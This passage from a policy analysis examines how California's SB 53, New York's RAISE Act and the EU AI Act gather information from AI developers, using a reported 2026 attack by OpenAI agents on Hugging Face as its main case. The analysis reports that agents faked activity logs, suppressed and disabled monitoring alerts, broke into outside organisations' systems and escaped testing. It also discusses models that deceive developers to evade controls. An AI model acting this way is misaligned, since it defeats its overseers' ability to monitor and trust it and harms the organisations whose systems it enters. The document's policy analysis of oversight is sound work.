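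Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, nobody reported a death or injury |
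| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, for the same reason |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, nobody reported harm on that scale |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category does not apply to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, and an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The dispute would therefore be about whether the faked logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act provides no way to measure that, and the developer decides first.

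A later discovery seems to fit the category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have filed a confidential report about it, but the public has no way to know.

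Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover several other cases either, including one in May when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and break-ins by agents from Anthropic and Meta. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

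### What the state learned by other means

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the two claims are based on the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

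According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has not confirmed that these incidents were separate cyberattacks. If they all fell below SB 53's threshold, as Snow believes the Hugging Face attack did, the state's annual summary would include none of them.

General legal powers do not fully make up for a narrow disclosure law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says it still does not know the scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). Fifteen states have also jointly demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

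OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the state appears to be singling out OpenAI. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Where to set the threshold

SB 53 collects information about disasters. Unlike loan defaults, disasters are too rare to give a developer a track record. Losses of control during testing are common enough, but most appear to fall below the Act's threshold.

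The threshold could also be too low. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to file a report within 15 days on each of the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios described, regulators would have a hard time finding the important ones.

A better rule might require developers to report promptly whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, and to report regularly, in a standard form, how many lesser failures they found. Developers would then have had to report the Hugging Face attack even though nobody was hurt. The number of lesser failures would still depend on how hard each developer looks for them, so the state would also need to know how much activity each developer monitored.

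### Why OpenAI asked for a wider law

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security.

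This proposal addresses a problem that a wider reporting duty alone would not solve, because a developer cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. However, the passages Engadget quotes are about monitoring and security, and a duty to monitor would give the state more information only if developers also had to report what they found.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that the company did not oppose the bill and only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supported the bill, claims that OpenAI tried to "gut" it.

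OpenAI said in its post that states were laying the foundation for a national standard, so it may have wanted to help shape rules that it expected to face anyway. It may also have been motivated by competition. Disclosing its incident had already hurt its reputation, and a wider law would make rivals look for incidents of their own and perhaps disclose them. OpenAI could benefit from this whether or not the law was good for society, so its support is weak evidence about the effect on welfare, much like the best sellers' support for a certificate in the three-seller market.

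### Models that developers use only in-house

A developer must publish the transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and sharing it mainly for testing does not count. The developer can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing anything about that particular model.

Internal use of a model can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper point out that developers sometimes remove safeguards from internal models so that they comply with any request, and may let these models change the company's code or start training runs. Users and independent researchers can notice when a public model misbehaves, but only the developer can observe an internal one. By comparison, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

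SB 53 covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper identify several gaps. A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the Act does not define "extensively". The Act also doesn't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary. A developer that updates an internal model every week would change it about 13 times between summaries.

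The state may not know which companies the Act covers, because developers do not have to register and outsiders can't easily measure how much computing power went into a model. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem because regulators need information to oversee internal use but can get it only through oversight.

A federal bill that Kwon and Casper also examined has different weaknesses. It would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to ask. It also has no way to enforce its rules against a model that stays in-house. A regulator therefore needs both regular reports that show where to look and the power to demand more information.

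### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, divides public from private information in much the same way. Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026 and found that the act also requires summaries of internal risk, but not the underlying test data, and has no independent verification.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to register, so the state will know which companies should be filing reports, but not which models they use internally. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, so New York will learn about it sooner. The shorter deadline does not help with incidents that fall below the reporting threshold. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, unlike California's SB 53, so New York is less likely to hear about risks that a company has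 left out of its reports.

Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits starting in 2028. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can examine and who sees the findings.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why these details matter. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, and their work revealed much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

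Auditors may also hold back because they want AI labs to invite them again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

### Auditors that developers do not have to use

California passed two laws in 2026 to create a more reliable supply of auditors. Random Length News describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires companies to use these auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

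Voluntary audits could still be useful, because they would let a safe developer prove more than it can with its own documents. But someone, such as an insurer or a corporate buyer, has to offer better terms in return for the proof, as with the student cards in Pram's cinema example. If nobody does, developers have little reason to pay for an audit, especially those with the most to hide.

### The recommendations of November 2026

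In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. On 18 November, he released their proposals, which a panel of four outside experts helped prepare.

The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. CalMatters reports that officials might also assign auditors to developers, which would reduce the pressure that Saurous described.

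California's proposal would require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This may be the most important change for private information, because the state would see test results that now stay with the developer. The public would not necessarily see them, so the proposal could avoid much of the security risk of publication.

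Other proposals would widen incident reporting and shorten its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state some information about internal models.

The state could order a developer to shut down a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

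The proposed shutdown power would let regulators act on what they learn. In the earlier example, the threat of a permanent block led an AI developer to stop testing, while a rule that allowed release after a repair did not. The shutdown power is closer to the repair rule because the order would be temporary. Testing would also be compulsory, so a developer could not legally skip it to avoid bad news.

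One proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This could work against the other proposals because, although developers would still have to undergo compulsory audits, the surcharge would discourage them from paying for extra checks.

None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

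### The argument over disclosure first

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers know too little to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later.

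The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The cost of compliance is probably modest for the largest companies, since the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. The Act makes those commitments legally binding and exempts smaller companies from most of the paperwork.

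The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as part of an approach that trusts companies to manage risk and lets government bodies verify their claims. The Act fits the verification part less well, because it gives no government body the power to inspect a company or test its models. The report recommends stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. Several of its contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services.

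Critics think California could have had stronger rules sooner. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols but warned that the bill could hold back innovation. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nobody can test these claims, and audits might have missed the flaw that the agents exploited.

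US Representative Ro Khanna, another opponent of SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill, because he thinks the federal government should regulate AI. Fryer's broader concern is that a developer who knows more than the regulator will behave strategically. That concern also applies to disclosure laws and audits, though audits leave less room for strategic behavior.

Events in 2026 partly support both sides. California moved from a transparency law to detailed proposals for verification in little more than a year, roughly as supporters of disclosure had hoped. However, the known evidence behind those proposals came mostly from a cyberattack, the companies' voluntary disclosures and outside investigators. SB 53 did not require a report of the attack that prompted the proposals.

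## What the European Union requires and can ask for later

California needed an investigation to learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, because SB 53 doesn't let regulators demand more than the reports it lists. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer first reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The same law then lets the AI Office demand more information or test the model.

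### What the AI Office receives first

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, so the EU should be able to identify the companies its law covers more easily than California can.

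Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific commitments. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

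| What a signatory provides | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework for managing systemic risk | The AI Office | Within five business days of confirming it |
| A safety and security report on each model | The AI Office | By the time of release |
| Serious incidents | The AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| The model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build products on it | From release |
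| Summaries of the framework and model report | The public | Where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office | On request |

In the model report, the developer gives its test results and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, so the AI Office can later ask whether any of them have been met. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim report on time.

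A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category matters most here because a breach counts even if nobody is hurt. California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold. In Europe, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

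### What developers can summarise or withhold

Signatories may remove details from the public summaries if publishing them would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office gets the framework and model report without redactions, except those that national security laws require.

Even an unredacted report is the developer's own account. The code asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any others that are important for understanding the risk. If 10% of the outputs show a problem that the developer has overlooked or played down, five random samples have a 59% chance of containing none of them. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples later, which is an easy way to check a suspicious result. But the developer draws the samples, so the AI Office would do better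 to choose the test runs itself.

The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only what is strictly necessary. Developers therefore have less to lose by being honest. As in California, confidentiality also prevents independent critics from seeing weak assessments. The EU can partly make up for this with a panel of 60 independent experts, described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, who can advise the AI Office under a duty of confidentiality.

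A provider that has not signed the code has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them in another adequate way. Because it has not promised to deliver a model report in the code's form, the AI Office may have to ask for the contents piece by piece. The Commission has warned that providers outside the code may therefore receive more requests for information. The Commission also takes a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

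This gives developers a choice between regular reporting with fewer questions and less reporting with more questions. Their choice probably reveals little about how safe they are. A safe company might refuse to sign the code because it dislikes the chapter on copyright, and a risky one might sign because it expects few hard questions.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission used to depend on developers' goodwill to examine their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the enforcement powers started.

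Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describe four steps, which the Commission can take as a case becomes more serious:

- **Requests for information.** The provider must supply documents and any further information needed to show that it complies.
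- **Evaluation of the model.** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.
- **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, can restrict the model's availability in the EU.
- **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The third step resembles the rule in the earlier testing example that allowed release after a repair, so it should discourage testing less than an outright ban would. However, a developer can choose not to offer a model in the EU. Europeans would then lose its benefits, but someone elsewhere could still use it to launch a cyberattack that harms them.

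### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting them on the 26th.)

The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This safety inquiry was smaller than news reports of more than 30 recipients suggest. According to Mondaq, that figure covers a separate set of requests about copyright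 and training data, sent to companies that had not published the required summaries.

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, although Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The distinction made little practical difference, because Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying that every company had replied.

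By October, the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

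Virkkunen's explanation for these questions is the clearest evidence so far that much remains private after a first report. The companies had filed incident reports, but she told Portuguese journalists that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the second round of questions revealed anything important.

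### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. The Act does exempt research and testing before release. But it also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, which suggests that it can apply before a model is on the market.

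A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said the rules do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

A court may have to settle this, and the AI Office's access to a good deal of information depends on the answer. If the lawyers are right, a developer could refuse to answer questions about failures that happened before release, which are often the best warning of what a model might do afterwards. Under the official's interpretation, the AI Office can ask questions once a model has got out, but the developer may be the only one who knows that it has.

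### How a second question changes the first answer

A developer that leaves something out of its report risks the AI Office finding out later. An employee could report the omission anonymously through a tool described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Another regulator may also have asked the same question. If OpenAI reported far fewer incidents to the Commission than the 80 or more it reported to California, the Commission could ask why.

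Suppose admitting a bad test result would delay a release and cost a developer €60 million. If the largest possible penalty were about €1 million, close to California's limit for one violation, the developer would save money by hiding the result even if discovery were certain. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to €600 million. At that maximum, hiding the result would save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below 10%.

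That calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of it, €60 million, the developer would gain from hiding the result unless discovery were certain. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. The law need not be weak as a result, because an order to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than a fine. US pressure might weaken it, however. Bloomberg points out that formal proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

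The first report also helps the AI Office decide which models to examine. Suppose 3 of 30 models have a serious hidden fault and the AI Office can examine 6. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.6 of the faulty models on average. If 10 of the 30 reports are vague about cyber tests and 2 of the faulty models are among those 10, it will find 1.2 on average by choosing its 6 from that group. Developers would soon learn that vague reports attract questions and write more polished ones, so the AI Office should keep some of its checks random.

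Unlike questioning the developer, testing a model directly produces information the developer never had. In the earlier testing example, compulsory tests raised welfare from 6 to 15. A regulator that ran the tests itself before release, at the same cost, would achieve the same gain, and testing only a third of such models would raise average welfare to 9. An evaluation by the AI Office would bring less benefit if it came after the model had already done damage.

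### What the AI Office still cannot find out

The AI Office has to know enough to request the right information. A request about break-ins at other companies will not uncover a model that deceived its own developer, unless the developer mentions it. Broader requests avoid this problem but give staff more documents to read. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

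It can also obtain only what the developer recorded or what someone can still test. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and in that case even an honest answer will be incomplete. Records can be false, like the logs that agents faked in the Hugging Face attack. Testing a model's current version may not show how an earlier version behaved in July with its safeguards switched off.

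In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That seems a better use of money than adding more reporting duties, because the Commission can already legally request information but has few ways to check it.

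The reports are also hard to compare. The code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling how a risk could lead to harm, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Two careful developers could therefore reach very different estimates for similar models.

### Different details for different recipients

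The 22 experts at the workshop behind that paper favoured *tiered disclosure*, in which each recipient gets the detail that suits its legal role and security clearance. The EU already does this to some extent, with summaries for the public, technical information for companies that build on a model and fuller reports for the AI Office. Under the workshop's version, a cybersecurity agency might see a detailed attack scenario that the AI Office's copyright staff would not.

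Some participants thought that sharing a risk model's structure is often more useful than sharing its exact numbers. For a cyberattack, the structure is the chain of steps from finding a software flaw to shutting down a hospital, and the numbers are the estimated chances of success at each step. Someone who sees only the structure can still notice that the developer forgot a step, while an attacker learns less about which step the AI model makes easiest.

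Participants also wanted legal protection for developers that report a danger in good faith before they can fix it. This protection has to be compatible with the fines for misleading answers. It could, for instance, stop courts from using the report as evidence against the developer but leave the developer liable for the harm and for anything it concealed. If the protection also covered the harm, a developer could avoid liability for releasing a dangerous model by reporting the danger first.

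The workshop gathered opinions and did not test whether such protection makes companies more open. Participants also proposed that a trusted body outside government and industry collect reports, citing NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. Companies might tell such a body more than they would tell a regulator. But if it passed the reports on without names, this would conflict with the EU's approach, because the AI Office would not know which developer to question next.
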